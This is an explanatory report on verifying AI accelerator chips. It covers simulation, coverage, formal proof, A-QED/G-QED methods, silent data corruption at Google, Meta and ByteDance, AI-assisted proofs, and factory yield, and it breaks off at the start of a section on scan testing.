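# Can AI accelerator hardware be verified well enough for safety-relevant use? Design verification, chip testing and undetected defects

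## How a chip is made, how it can be wrong, and what "verified" means

An AI accelerator is a chip built for matrix arithmetic, which makes up most of the work of training and running AI models. The two main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), sold by NVIDIA and a few competitors, and tensor processing units (TPUs), which Google designs for its own data centres. Hardware verification, in the loose sense, is everything engineers do to find out whether such a chip computes what it should. It starts before the chip is made and, at the largest operators, continues until the chip is taken out of service.

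The subject drew wide attention from 2021, when Google, Meta and other cloud companies began to report processors that had passed the manufacturer's tests but still returned wrong results with no error signal. Engineers call this silent data corruption (SDC). The usual estimate is that about one processor in a thousand can produce it. Dimitris Gizopoulos of the University of Athens points out on the blog of SIGARCH, a professional group for computer architects, that this figure does not show how many wrong results those processors produce.

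### What an accelerator contains

For analysing faults, it helps to divide an accelerator into four kinds of parts: matrix units, more general arithmetic cores, control logic and memory. The TPU is the clearest example. Google Cloud's *TPU architecture* describes a chip with one or more TensorCores, each with matrix units, a vector unit and a scalar unit. In recent versions, a matrix unit is a grid of 256 by 256 multiply-accumulators, small circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. Each one passes its sum directly to its neighbour, so the intermediate values never go through memory. The vector unit does arithmetic other than matrix multiplication, and the scalar unit calculates memory addresses and determines the order of operations. The model's parameters are stored in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips in the same package.

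A GPU divides the same parts among many more, smaller blocks. NVIDIA says its Rubin GPU has 336 billion transistors on two pieces of silicon, with 224 blocks called streaming multiprocessors. Each block combines general arithmetic cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores, with matrix units called Tensor Cores, of which the whole chip has 896. A central scheduler distributes the work, the blocks share a large on-chip memory, or cache, and up to 288 GB of HBM holds data that doesn't fit in the cache. Engineers have to design all of this correctly, and the factory then has to reproduce every transistor in every copy.

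### From specification to data centre

A chip begins as a specification, a document that fixes what every operation must return for given inputs. Designers then write the chip as code in a hardware description language such as SystemVerilog. This code, called RTL (register-transfer level), describes how values move between the chip's storage cells at each tick of the clock. The designer's verification team checks the RTL against the specification, partly by simulating it on very large numbers of inputs and partly by proving chosen properties mathematically. This is design verification in the strict sense, and a buyer usually cannot repeat it. *SiliFuzz* (Serebryany, Lifantsev and colleagues, 2021) describes a Google system that tests CPUs, the general-purpose processors in servers, with some 500,000 short generated programs. The engineers had to treat the chips as opaque because Google buys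 them from other companies and does not see their RTL. Google's position is different with TPUs, which it both designs and operates.

Software next translates the RTL into logic gates and the wires between them, and then into the geometric layout that a foundry, a contract chip factory, prints onto silicon. The designer checks that each translation preserved the function and that signals arrive in time for the next clock tick. When the first chips come back, the designer's engineers run them in a laboratory to look for design errors that simulation missed. This step, called post-silicon validation, is much faster than simulation. *Veritas* (Chatzopoulos, Karystinos and colleagues, 2025) gives a speed of 600,000 instructions per second for a detailed CPU simulator, while the real chips run at 1.6 to 3 billion clock cycles per second. Post-silicon validation can also reveal electrical design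 errors, which appear only at certain voltages, frequencies or temperatures and which a simulation of the logic alone cannot show.

After the design has been checked, the manufacturer tests each chip at the factory. It runs scan tests, which load chosen values into the storage cells, run a clock cycle and read out the result, and functional tests, which run programs. Caroline Trippel of Stanford University, also writing for SIGARCH, says this testing takes seconds or perhaps minutes per chip, because factory time is expensive. Software derives the scan tests and their expected answers from the gate-level design, so a chip that faithfully reproduces a design error passes them. Similarly, a correct proof about the RTL doesn't show whether a particular chip has a broken wire.

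The buyer takes over testing in the data centre. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) recounts that operators used to stop testing after a trial run before service, because they assumed that error detectors inside the hardware would catch later faults. Testing now continues after machines enter service. *Silent Data Corruption by 10× Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing* (Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google tests the assembled machines, tests them again after installation, and then tests them throughout service, in idle cycles or while a machine is out for repair. Google tells its cloud customers that it screens the fleet again when a substantially better test becomes available and replaces any CPU in which it finds a defect.

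The meaning of "verified" therefore depends on what was verified. For a design, it means that the code agreed with the specification wherever it was checked. For an individual chip, it usually means that the chip behaved as the design predicts during a short factory test or the operator's latest screening, which may be weeks old. Neither shows that a particular answer from the chip is right, so the answer itself has to be checked.

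### Five ways a chip can be wrong

A *design error* is a mistake in the drawing, so most or all copies share it. One example is an error in how some Intel CPUs handle jump instructions. Serebryany and colleagues keep machines with this error in a quarantine pool to check that their testing system works, since a specially built test program triggers the error with high probability. Design errors can typically be reproduced this reliably once someone knows the trigger, but finding the trigger is hard.

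A *manufacturing defect* is a flaw in one copy of a chip, such as a wire that is too thin or a transistor that switches too slowly. The location varies between defective chips, and often only one core is affected. Many defects corrupt results only intermittently, depending on the voltage, the temperature and the instructions that ran just before, so a defective chip can pass a short test.

Other chips are sound when the factory tests them and fail later. Engineers distinguish *early-life failure*, in which a weak chip begins to fail within weeks or months, from *ageing*, the slow wear that affects every transistor and that designers allow for with margins of voltage and speed. Specialists disagree about which of the two causes the silent errors. Mitra and colleagues doubt that ageing plays much part, because Google usually sees the failures long before the chips reach their expected lifetime.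 Google sent a selected group of defective chips back to vendors for analysis, and 29% of them failed tests that they had earlier passed. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, attributes the errors to ageing. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only a quarter of ByteDance's confirmed GPU cases appeared in testing before deployment, and that 40% appeared around a year after it.

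Those dates don't establish when a defect arose, because they record when somebody first noticed an error. A defect that was there from the start but rarely caused errors would also turn up late. ByteDance's better evidence is that an affected GPU's error rate typically climbs once the errors begin, which does look like progressive damage. Both companies may be right about their own fleets, since ByteDance's GPUs run heavy training work for months. For GPUs in general, *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of permanent faults in model training, lists all three origins: defects that escape testing, latent defects that become active early, and wear-out.

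A *transient upset* leaves the circuit undamaged. A neutron from cosmic rays, or an alpha particle from the chip's own packaging, releases charge in the silicon and flips a stored bit. The event lasts an instant, but the wrong value stays until something overwrites it. *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator on a Zynq UltraScale+* (2026) describes an example from a radiation test of a small image-classifying accelerator. In one block of 100 images, the first 61 answers were correct and the remaining 39 were all "bird", although the set contained no picture of a bird. The answers kept arriving every 23 to 24 milliseconds and the system log stayed empty, so a monitor that watched only those signals would have missed the fault. Upsets are rare outside such tests. Meta (2025) puts radiation faults at about one per million devices, compared with about one per thousand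 for silent corruption.

The remaining possibility is *deliberate alteration*. Someone with access to the design files, the design software or the factory could add or change circuitry so that the chip misbehaves under conditions they choose, in every copy or only in selected ones. Because the alteration is planned rather than accidental, they can pick a trigger that no ordinary test will ever produce.

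### Two problems in one question

Nearly all the operators' evidence concerns flaws in individual copies of a chip. Mitra and colleagues count chips with manufacturing defects that the factory tests missed, and leave out chips that Google replaced because of design errors. Operators attribute a problem to an individual copy largely because it stays with one machine. Google's engineers, for instance, call a CPU defective only if they can reproduce the problem on the same core over several days, while its identical neighbours run the same programs correctly.

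The attribution is uncertain. Vendors could find nothing wrong with 36% of the chips that Google returned for analysis, and Mitra and colleagues acknowledge that design errors may explain some of these. The testing method can also miss design errors. Serebryany and colleagues obtained the expected answer for each test program by running it on Google's own processors, and kept only the programs on which all processor types agreed. A mistake shared by every type therefore became the expected answer, and when only one type made a mistake, the engineers dropped the program. The fleet reports therefore give little information about how many design errors exist.

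Asking whether AI hardware is "verified" thus raises two questions: whether anyone can show that a design with hundreds of billions of transistors is correct, and whether anyone can find the few defective chips made from it. The abstract of *SiliFuzz* attributes both the "logic bugs and electrical defects" that escape testing to growing complexity, but the paper concentrates on the defects. Each problem needs its own solution, because a better proof of the design would not remove defective chips from a data centre and better factory tests would not correct design errors.

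### What a fault does, and why memory protection stops at the memory

Most server software copes with crashes, because its authors planned for them. What a fault does to a running program therefore matters as much as how often faults occur. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, a study from NVIDIA, use the four outcomes that the Open Compute Project, an industry body for data-centre hardware, has defined:

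- **Masked:** the fault has no effect on the output, for example because the program goes on to multiply the wrong number by zero.
- **Corrected:** the hardware detects the error and repairs it.
- **Detected but unrecoverable:** the hardware notices the error and cannot repair it, so it raises an alarm and the program usually stops.
- **Silent:** the output is wrong and nothing signals it.

Tung and colleagues simulated a GPU at the level of its logic gates, fixed one wire at a time permanently to 0 or 1, and ran 63 small test programs. About 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption, and about 28,000 ended in a detected error or a hang. The faults were artificial, and the team kept only those the programs could reach, so the results don't predict the split in a data centre. They do mean that a fault that affects a program has a good chance of raising no alarm.

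The obvious remedy is an error-correcting code (ECC), which works for memory. When the memory stores a number, it also stores a few check bits computed from that number. On reading, it recomputes the check bits, and the pattern of mismatches identifies a single flipped bit, which the hardware flips back. NVIDIA lists this correction among the features of its recent GPU generations. If the GPU can't correct an error but can contain it, it marks the affected region of memory as unusable, and applications that weren't using that region carry on, according to NVIDIA's *Response to Uncorrectable Contained ECC Errors*. The standard code reliably detects two flipped bits but can miss larger groups. For that reason, *Characterizing and Mitigating Soft Errors in GPU DRAM* reports neutron-beam measurements of how errors cluster in GPU memory and proposes codes that reduce the risk of silent corruption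 by up to five orders of magnitude.

ECC works because memory should return exactly what was stored. A multiplier produces a new value, and the check bits for its two inputs do not, in general, turn into check bits for the product. If the product is wrong, the memory that receives it computes check bits from the wrong number, so ECC does not detect the error. In a TPU's matrix unit, the running sums pass from circuit to circuit without being stored in memory, so ECC never checks them.

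Designers can protect arithmetic by other means. Tung and colleagues estimate that detecting errors by duplicate execution takes twice the hardware or time, and that correcting them by majority vote takes three times as much. Chatzopoulos and colleagues explain that designers are reluctant to add anything to arithmetic units because these units limit a processor's clock rate. In their survey of CPU parts, caches have light to strong protection, while arithmetic units have weak protection or none and are the most likely source of silent errors. They rank control logic as a small risk because a fault there usually crashes the program. The risk may be larger in GPUs. In NVIDIA's simulation, many control faults triggered an alarm, but those that went undetected often corrupted between 20% and 75% of the output of a whole multiprocessor.

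Field evidence supports the theory. Zheng and colleagues compared ByteDance's defective GPUs with healthy ones and found that ECC error counts were unrelated to the wrong results, and that temperatures, clock frequencies and status registers all looked normal.

### Three uses and an inference

How much a hardware error matters depends on what the accelerator is doing. In one case, a company trains a model for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, runs safety evaluations on the finished model, and releases it based on the results. An error can change the model during training or mislead the company about the model during evaluation.

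A second use is serving, where the model answers users. Either the model or a monitor, often another model that reads the traffic, has to catch dangerous content such as instructions for making a weapon. Nobody reviews the output after that, so one wrong result can let dangerous content through. Meta warns that corrupted results in serving can bypass privacy and integrity policies.

Finally, a model may control physical equipment, which can act on a wrong output before anyone can review it. Lecture slides by Timothy Jones at the University of Cambridge list self-driving cars, nuclear power stations and medical devices as places where people want to be sure that a processor is correct. Many industries mandate error detection, according to the same slides. Chip makers aim for close to zero defective parts per million for cars, compared with 100 for commercial products, according to Trippel's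 SIGARCH article.

Processors have become too complex to verify completely, either before or after manufacture. Operators of several of the world's largest fleets report that chips that passed every test return wrong results without warning. GPUs and TPUs go through the same kinds of design checks and factory tests, contain even more transistors, and devote much of their area to arithmetic circuits that memory error-correcting codes don't protect. These facts can easily lead to the conclusion that nobody can verify AI accelerators well enough to rely on them in any of the three uses, where an error could do serious harm.

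## Verifying the design before and after the first chips are made

Engineers can prove that some circuits inside an accelerator return the correct result for every possible input. They cannot prove this for a whole accelerator, because the chip can be in too many states to check and nobody has completely specified what it should do in each one.

### Simulation with random inputs

Most design verification is simulation. A simulator is a program that reads the RTL and calculates the value of every signal at each clock tick. Engineers surround the simulated design with a test environment, in which a generator sends inputs and a checker judges the outputs. Engineers can't write enough tests by hand, so the generator picks random inputs within rules they set, a method called constrained random simulation. For a matrix unit, the rules might allow any matrix size the hardware accepts and make the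 generator pick awkward values more often, such as infinities and the largest numbers the format can hold.

The checker usually gets the correct answer from a reference model, a separate program, often in C or C++, that computes what the specification requires without imitating the circuits. Engineers also write assertions into the RTL. These are conditions that must always hold, such as "this queue never accepts an entry when it is full". When an output differs from the reference model or an assertion fails, an engineer traces the error to its origin, corrects the design or the model, and runs the tests again. The *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), which the software company Siemens EDA runs with Wilson Research Group, surveyed 604 people on chip projects and put verification at roughly half of project time.

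A checker is only as reliable as the reference it compares the design with. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested several open-source designs in *VeriSegue*, including Gemmini, a research matrix accelerator. Gemmini's reference model gave no warning in 53 cases in which assertions inside the hardware failed. Comparing only the final outputs with that model would have missed these failures.

### What coverage measures

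Engineers decide when to stop running random tests by measuring coverage, the share of a defined list of items that the tests have exercised. For code coverage, software derives the list from the RTL and includes every line, every branch of every decision, and every step that the chip's control circuits can take from one state to another. For toggle coverage, the list contains the individual bits of wires and storage cells, and a bit counts as covered once it has changed both from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. For functional coverage, engineers write the list themselves from the specification. One entry might be "a multiplication of the largest size arrives while the output queue is full".

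A coverage percentage depends heavily on which items are counted. In the designs that He and colleagues tested, toggle entries outnumbered entries for lines, branches and control steps by six to twelve times, so a single overall figure would mostly measure toggling. They ignored toggles when deciding whether their test generator had stopped making progress.

A design can reach full coverage and still contain errors. The best evidence comes from a study by a team from Stanford University, Siemens EDA and the chip maker Infineon. *G-QED* (Chattopadhyay, Devarajegowda and colleagues, 2023) examined two small AI accelerators in the final stages of an industrial project. The project's engineers had spent 370 person-days on random simulation and formal verification, and had approved both designs after reaching 100% code coverage and 100% functional coverage. The researchers then applied a different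 method and found nine more bugs. Five were errors in the RTL that appeared only after a complex sequence of operations, and four came from inaccuracies in the specification.

One bug, which the team adapted from a commercial design, shows how this happens. A queue inside the accelerator can hold 15 entries, but the signal that stops new inputs comes too late, and a sixteenth entry overwrites the one before it. The queue fills up only if the circuit that receives the results stops accepting them for long enough. Tests can run every line of the queue's code without sending a sixteenth entry. Code coverage records that a line ran, but not in which combination of circumstances it ran or whether the checker looked at the result. Functional coverage can include such combinations, but only those somebody thought of.

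### Emulation

Simulating a whole large chip is slow, perhaps a thousand clock cycles a second. Emulation is faster. Engineers load the RTL into a machine made of reconfigurable circuits, which then behaves like the future chip at roughly a million cycles a second. That is fast enough to start an operating system, run the real driver software and execute a small AI model months before the factory delivers the first chips.

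Emulation finds errors that appear only when hardware and software run together, such as a driver sending commands in an order the designers did not expect. But its inputs come from real programs, which tend to repeat common sequences of operations and seldom produce the unlikely combinations of events that a random test generator can create. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) warns that a product may still fail when its parts interact under real conditions, even if the design has reached its coverage targets, passed its formal checks and started its software in emulation.

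### How many cases there are

The alternative to sampling is to try everything. For some of an accelerator's operations this is possible, and simple arithmetic shows which.

Modern AI models do much of their arithmetic in low-precision formats. One of the most common, BF16, stores a number in 16 bits. A multiplier for two BF16 numbers has 32 input bits, so it has about 4.3 billion (2^32) possible inputs. A program that checks a million inputs a second can check them all in 72 minutes. But an accelerator normally adds the product to a 32-bit running sum, so the full operation has 64 input bits and 2^64 possible inputs. If all three operands have 32 bits, as in ordinary single-precision arithmetic, there are 2^96 possible inputs.

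| What varies | Number of cases | Time to try them all |
|---|---|---|
| Two BF16 operands | 2^32, about 4.3 × 10^9 | 72 minutes at 10^6 tests a second |
| Two BF16 operands and a 32-bit running sum | 2^64, about 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days at 10^12 tests a second |
| Three 32-bit operands | 2^96, about 7.9 × 10^28 | 2,500 years at 10^18 tests a second |
| 4,000 storage cells | 2^4000, about 10^1204 | out of reach at any speed |

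The fastest supercomputers perform about 10^18 arithmetic operations a second, and even at that rate testing the third row is infeasible. Testing the second row would take a lot of computing but is conceivable, and testing the first is easy.

The first three rows count the inputs to one operation and assume that the circuit starts from rest. The last row concerns the chip's internal state, which is everything in its storage cells, including half-finished calculations, queues, counters and settings. The two AI accelerators in the Chattopadhyay study had about 4,000 storage cells each, enough to hold 2^4000 different combinations of values. The chip can't reach all of these, but nobody can list the ones it can reach, so they can't all be tested. Testing a low-precision multiplier on all 2^32 possible inputs therefore shows that it works when nothing else is going on, but not that the right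 operands arrive when the memory is late and a queue is full.

### Proof instead of testing

In formal verification, software turns the design and a statement about it into a mathematical problem. It then looks for a proof of the statement or an input that breaks it, without trying the cases one by one.

The simplest form of formal verification for arithmetic is equivalence checking. The tool receives two descriptions of the same function, such as the RTL of a circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers and adds a third, and its reference model in C. It then checks whether any input makes their outputs differ. If none does, the two agree on all 2^96 cases, even though the tool never ran each one. Designers also use equivalence checking after each translation of the design, for example to show that the logic gates compute the same function as the RTL. *FormalRTL* (2026) describes AI agents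 that write hardware code and check it against such a C or C++ model. The paper explains that this is useful because simulation often misses rare cases in circuits that consist mostly of arithmetic.

Intel's 1993 Pentium processor performed division using a table of 1,066 entries, five of which wrongly contained zero. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Thomas Nicely, a mathematician at Lynchburg College in Virginia, found the flaw in 1994, after the chip went on sale, and Intel set aside $475 million for replacements and related costs. Intel calculated that the error affected about one in nine billion random pairs of numbers. A 66 MHz Pentium needed up to 39 clock cycles for a division, so a finished chip could have tried nine billion pairs in about an hour and a half, if correct answers were available for comparison. Simulating the same run at a thousand cycles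 a second would have taken 11 years. Chip makers have since made formal proof of arithmetic units standard practice.

For circuits whose behaviour depends on their history, engineers use model checking. They state a property, for example that the chip eventually answers every request, and the tool examines every state the design can reach. If the property fails, the tool prints a sequence of inputs that reproduces the error. The number of states grows exponentially with the number of storage cells, so engineers often settle for bounded model checking, which considers every possible input sequence but only up to a certain number of clock cycles. It can miss errors that appear later. If a 32-bit counter overflows and corrupts a result after 4.3 billion cycles, a bound of 100 cycles will not reveal it, though a chip running at 2 GHz reaches the overflow in about two seconds.

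The bounds can be very small. *QED* (Ravi, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) examined the verification of memory ordering, the rules for when one processor core sees what another has written. It reports that earlier bounded methods did not scale in practice beyond seven instructions across all threads.

Engineers can avoid the bound by using induction. They prove that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds at one clock tick it also holds at the next. The second step usually fails until somebody adds invariants, which are further facts about the design that also remain true from tick to tick. Finding invariants takes skill and time, so for decades the strongest proofs were limited to designs for which someone could afford an expert.

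Accelerators are easier to verify where their circuits repeat, as in a matrix unit, which contains thousands of copies of the same small circuit. *TensorLift* (2026) describes a system that extracts a description of what each instruction computes from an accelerator's RTL, then proves that the description matches the circuit's bit-level behaviour. For a grid of multiply-accumulators, it proves this for one of them in about 25 milliseconds, and the result applies to every copy, however large the grid. This partly addresses the concern about verifying hundreds of billions of transistors. The scheduler, the memory system and the connections between blocks do not repeat in the same way, so the number of states is still the obstacle to verifying them.

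Verification is also limited by the specification, and more computing power does not remove this limit. A proof shows only that the design satisfies a statement people have written, so a design can pass while violating a requirement they left out. Equivalence checking will likewise miss a mistake that appears in both the reference model and the RTL. Processors have a relatively good specification, because their instruction set defines what each instruction must do. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Instruction-Level Abstraction (ILA)*, point out that this gave engineers a clean boundary between hardware and software, which chips full of specialised accelerators no longer have. They propose describing accelerators as if they also had instructions.

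### Checking an accelerator against itself

A group around Subhasish Mitra and Clark Barrett at Stanford found a way to do much of the verification without a specification. *A-QED Verification of Hardware Accelerators* (Singh, Lonsing and colleagues, 2020) starts from the observation that many accelerators should always give the same output for the same input, whatever they processed before. In A-QED, short for Accelerator Quick Error Detection, a model checker searches for an input sequence in which the same input occurs twice and gives two different outputs. Any such sequence reveals a bug, and nobody needs to know which output was right.

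One example is an accelerator with four buffers that take turns passing inputs to calculating units. A pause signal should stop the whole design, but someone forgot to connect it to the fourth buffer. If the pause comes on that buffer's turn, the buffer sends its input while the calculating unit is paused, and the input is lost. When work resumes, the buffer sends its next input, so the fourth output is the result for the eighth input. An ordinary test would find this bug only if it paused the design on the right cycle. The model checker considers all possible pauses, including the one that makes two equal inputs produce different outputs.

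A consistency check alone can't catch a circuit that always gives the same wrong answer. The researchers therefore define three properties:

- **Functional consistency:** equal inputs give equal outputs, at any point in any sequence.
- **Bounded response:** the accelerator accepts inputs and delivers outputs within a fixed number of steps.
- **Single-action correctness:** every input gives the output that the specification requires when the accelerator starts from its reset state and processes nothing else.

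An accelerator with single-action correctness, functional consistency and bounded response is provably correct for every input sequence, provided that it can always get back to its reset state. Suppose an input x arrives after some long history. If the accelerator had started from reset and received x alone, single-action correctness guarantees that the output would be right. If it then returned to reset, replayed the long history and received x again, functional consistency guarantees that the second output would equal the first, so it would also be right. Bounded response guarantees that the output arrives.

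The theorem also implies that every logic bug produces an inconsistent result, a consistently wrong result, or no result in the expected time. Vavelidou and colleagues state it in this form, and they have also seen inconsistent results on real defective CPUs. The Pentium's division error gave consistently wrong results, so only the single-action check would have found it. That check needs a specification, but only for one operation at a time, so there are few enough cases for complete tests or equivalence proofs.

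In theory the method finds every logic bug, but the model checker does not finish on large designs. On NVDLA, an open-source AI accelerator from NVIDIA with about 16 million logic gates, A-QED ran for 12 hours without completing. In *Scaling Up Hardware Accelerator Verification using A-QED with Functional Decomposition*, Chattopadhyay, Lonsing and colleagues (2021) split such designs into smaller parts and checked each separately. They proved that if the whole accelerator has a bug, a sufficiently strong consistency check on the parts will reveal it. On 109 faulty versions of various accelerators, some with over 200 million gates, their checks together found every bug that simulation had found.

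The experiments are less reassuring than the theorem, because the proof depends on the strong check, which timed out on 62 of the parts. On the large version of NVDLA, it completed for only 21 of the 46 parts to which it applied and found nine bugs. A weaker check, which compares inputs within a single batch, found eleven. The researchers also had to translate NVDLA by hand into sequential C code. This removed the parallelism and pipelining (the overlapping of successive operations), where timing errors arise, so they left out the check for missing responses on NVDLA.

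Many accelerators also violate the assumption that the same input always gives the same output, because one instruction may set a scaling factor that the next one uses. G-QED, the method in the 2023 industrial study, extends the idea to these designs. The model checker runs copies of the design side by side. One copy completes a history of operations, and the tool records the settings that remain. Another copy is still working through the same history when a new pair of operations arrives. A further copy reaches the same settings by any route, becomes idle, and then receives the same pair. The outputs for the pair must agree whether the chip was busy or idle. One of the nine bugs appeared only after a sequence of 16 operations, and the tool found it within five hours. The researchers spent 21 person-days in all.

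Those two accelerators had about 71,000 gates each. *G-QED for Pre-Silicon Verification*, a tutorial by Stanford and Siemens EDA, lists the conditions for using the method: the design must be of moderate size, have well-defined operations and an observable state, and be able to idle. *Quick & Thorough Verification of Processors and Hardware Accelerators*, a short presentation by the same group, describes the method as thorough for designs of up to half a million gates and sequences of up to about 100 clock cycles. It leaves bugs that need a trillion cycles to appear for future work. Since a simple gate takes four transistors, half a million gates is about two million transistors, while NVIDIA's Rubin GPU has 336 billion. Much of that total is memory and repeated blocks, so the gap is smaller than these figures suggest, but a proof for the complete chip is still far off.

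### Running the first chips

Real chips are better suited than simulators or emulators to finding bugs that take a trillion cycles to appear. A simulator running a thousand cycles a second would need 32 years to run that many, an emulator running a million cycles a second would need about 12 days, and a 2 GHz chip needs about eight minutes. When the first chips arrive, post-silicon validation teams run random programs, operating systems and real workloads on them day and night, at different voltages, frequencies and temperatures.

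Tests run faster on a chip than in simulation, but engineers can see less of what happens. In a simulation they can look at any signal at any moment, while on a chip they see only what reaches memory or the pins, plus whatever a few small recording buffers have kept. An error may corrupt a stored value that the program doesn't read until billions of cycles later. By the time the program crashes or prints a wrong number, the buffers no longer hold a record of the original error. The failure can also be hard to reproduce, because the exact timing of memory and other chips differs from run to run.

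Engineers shorten this delay by changing the test programs to perform each calculation twice and compare the results promptly, so that an error shows up soon after it occurs. The A-QED family grew out of this technique, and Vavelidou and colleagues later adapted it to search for defective chips in data centres.

Validation teams must also decide whether a failure comes from the logic or from the electrical behaviour of the circuit. A model checker can in principle reproduce a logic error from the RTL, but not an electrical one. *Symbolic Quick Error Detection Using Symbolic Initial State for Pre-Silicon Verification* presents a formal analysis method that can separate the two. The distinction matters because software can often avoid a logic error by not using the faulty feature, while an electrical error may require a lower clock speed or a higher voltage. If no such fix works, the company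 has to change the design and manufacture the chip again, which engineers call a respin.

### What gets through

Respins, in which a chip is revised and manufactured again, are common. Harry Foster, who runs Siemens EDA's verification survey, reported in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) that only 5% of respondents working on custom chips achieved first-silicon success, meaning that the first manufactured version could go into production. The figure was 14.4% two years earlier, and Foster told Semiconductor Engineering in *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* that it was historically around 30%.

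These numbers should be interpreted with care because Siemens EDA sells verification software and the survey's recruitment method changed in 2024. The change makes comparisons with earlier years uncertain, although 2024 and 2026 are comparable. The 2026 figure is based on 320 participants, an unusually large share of whom work on CPUs, GPUs and AI accelerators, which makes the sample more relevant to this report. Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies* adds that the decline up to 2024 was especially marked among companies that used to buy chips and now design their own, including the large cloud operators.

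Logic and functional errors remain a major cause of respins. They ranked first in the 2022 survey, according to SemiWiki's *The State of IC and ASIC Functional Verification*, followed by problems with analog circuits, power consumption, clocking and manufacturing yield. In 2026, participants also named firmware, safety, security and timing. Foster warns against looking for a single explanation.

A respin means that somebody found the error in time. The survey therefore shows how much escapes verification before manufacture, but gives little information about the errors that remain in chips customers receive. Intel and AMD publish lists of known design errors, or errata, for each CPU family, with each error's trigger, effect and workaround. The manufacturer plans no fix for many of these errors, so software must avoid the trigger for as long as the chip is in use. For accelerators, much of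 this knowledge is in drivers and compilers. The open-source compiler LLVM, for instance, contains workarounds for specific hardware bugs in AMD's GPUs. All these records cover only the errors that someone has found.

Design flaws also affect the largest accelerator makers. In October 2024, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, acknowledged that a design flaw had reduced the number of usable Blackwell GPUs from each wafer and said the company had corrected it. According to Huang, the chips worked, so the flaw was expensive but did not cause wrong answers.

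He and colleagues document a flaw that produced wrong answers in AxCore, an open-source research accelerator that saves circuitry by using approximate arithmetic. A circuit that rescales intermediate results mishandles a single extreme value, −65,536. The number format can represent this value but not its positive counterpart, 65,536, so the calculation overflows. An image classifier, ResNet-18, lost 47.8 percentage points of accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, and language models in a compressed number format failed completely, returning "not a number" instead of results. AxCore's own simulator reproduced the overflow, so comparing it with the hardware would have shown perfect agreement. The researchers found the error by comparing the hardware's output with an independent, exact calculation of the intended result. They then wrote a correction and checked it formally.

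AxCore isn't a commercial product, and NVIDIA or Google would probably notice an error that halves a model's accuracy. A design error that shifts results slightly, or only for rare inputs, would be much harder to notice. Identical GPUs would share it, so comparing their results would not reveal it.

### AI systems that write tests and proofs

AI has made verification work much cheaper in the past two years. Siemens EDA's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026) reports that 82.8% of the survey's participants use AI or machine learning beyond pilot projects, though only 9.0% have integrated it broadly. The survey's broad definition includes older optimisation techniques. The most common uses are finding the causes of failures, writing tests, and analysing coverage. NVIDIA is also using more AI in its own engineering. *Nvidia Accelerates Chip Engineering With AI Agents* (Burt, 2026) reports that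 Tim Costa, a vice president at the company, told journalists that the traditional design process can't keep pace. The gains he described were in speed, with NVIDIA's Vera processor running the simulation and formal tools 1.5 times as fast as a competing AMD chip.

*AgentDV* (2026) tested three AI models on writing test environments for chip designs. Its system runs each environment, measures what the tests missed, and prompts the model to write more. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 74.5% line coverage and 88.4% branch coverage, well short of the 100% that an industrial project demands, although stronger models have appeared since.

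VeriSegue, the system that found the AxCore error, combines a small model on the engineers' own computer with a large language model in the cloud. The small model quickly produces many tests. When its tests stop reaching new parts of the design, the large model analyzes the code around a condition that no test has triggered and works out steps that would trigger it. On five open-source designs, VeriSegue reached 20% to 41% more coverage than an earlier AI method in the same time. It also found 20 previously unknown causes of failure, 11 of them errors in the RTL. These discoveries are a stronger result than the coverage gain, because coverage is a weak measure of correctness.

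AI has made the most progress on proofs. In *CircuitProver*, Yang, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent 63 hardware designs, including arithmetic units, control circuits and memories. A conventional program translated each design into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The agent then proposed invariants and intermediate results, read Lean's error messages and tried again. It proved all 63 designs correct, and each proof holds for every size of the circuit, such as adders of any width. An agent without the special tools solved 92.1% of the tasks and needed twice as many rounds. *Rtl2lean* (2026) takes a similar approach, in which Lean must accept each intermediate result before the AI can use it.

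Lean checks each proof automatically and rejects any that doesn't hold, so engineers don't have to trust the AI's reasoning. Repairs can be checked automatically too. In *Open-Source LLM-Driven Formal Verification* (2026), a model checker gives an AI the exact input sequence that breaks a design, the AI changes the RTL, and the cycle repeats until the checker proves the design correct or the attempts run out. A successful repair satisfies the stated properties for all reachable inputs, which simulation could never show.

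These results ease the limit set by human labour, and in turn part of the limit set by the size of the state. Inductive proofs don't enumerate states, and engineers used few of them mainly because finding invariants took so much work. If AI agents can find invariants with little human effort, engineers can prove many more blocks of an accelerator correct, and prove them again after every change. However, the 63 designs are single blocks. A GPU's scheduler and memory system interact with everything else on the chip, so a proof about them would need invariants that cover all of those interactions.

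AI helps much less with errors in the specification. *A Verified Implementation of the L\*-Algorithm in Lean* (2026) describes a software project in which an AI agent wrote many of the proofs. Lean ensured that no change broke a proven property, but human reviewers still had to check that the theorems stated the intended properties. In CircuitProver, the AI even writes the formal specification from a description in ordinary language. The researchers test the specification by trying every input on small versions of the circuit, which catches many mistakes but not a requirement that the description left out. Four of the nine bugs in the industrial accelerators came from the specification, and a flawless proof against that specification would not have caught them.

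## Testing each chip at the factory

No factory makes billions of transistors without mistakes, so even a correct design produces some defective chips. Engineers call the share of chips without a defect the yield. Tahoori's university lecture *Quality Models and Yield Analysis* (2010) gives typical values from 10% to 90%. The factory test is meant to remove the defective chips. Engineers judge it by the defect level, the share of passing chips that are defective, usually given in defective parts per million (DPM). Mitra and colleagues report that the industry expects at most 100 to 500 DPM over the life of ordinary computing chips, but they estimate about 5,000 DPM for Google's fleet.

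### Scan test and automatic pattern generation

At each clock tick, the logic gates in a chip take values from some storage cells, calculate, and pass the results to others. Most of these cells have no connection to the chip's pins, so a tester can't set or read them directly. Designers therefore give nearly every cell a second input, which joins the cells into long chains in test mode.

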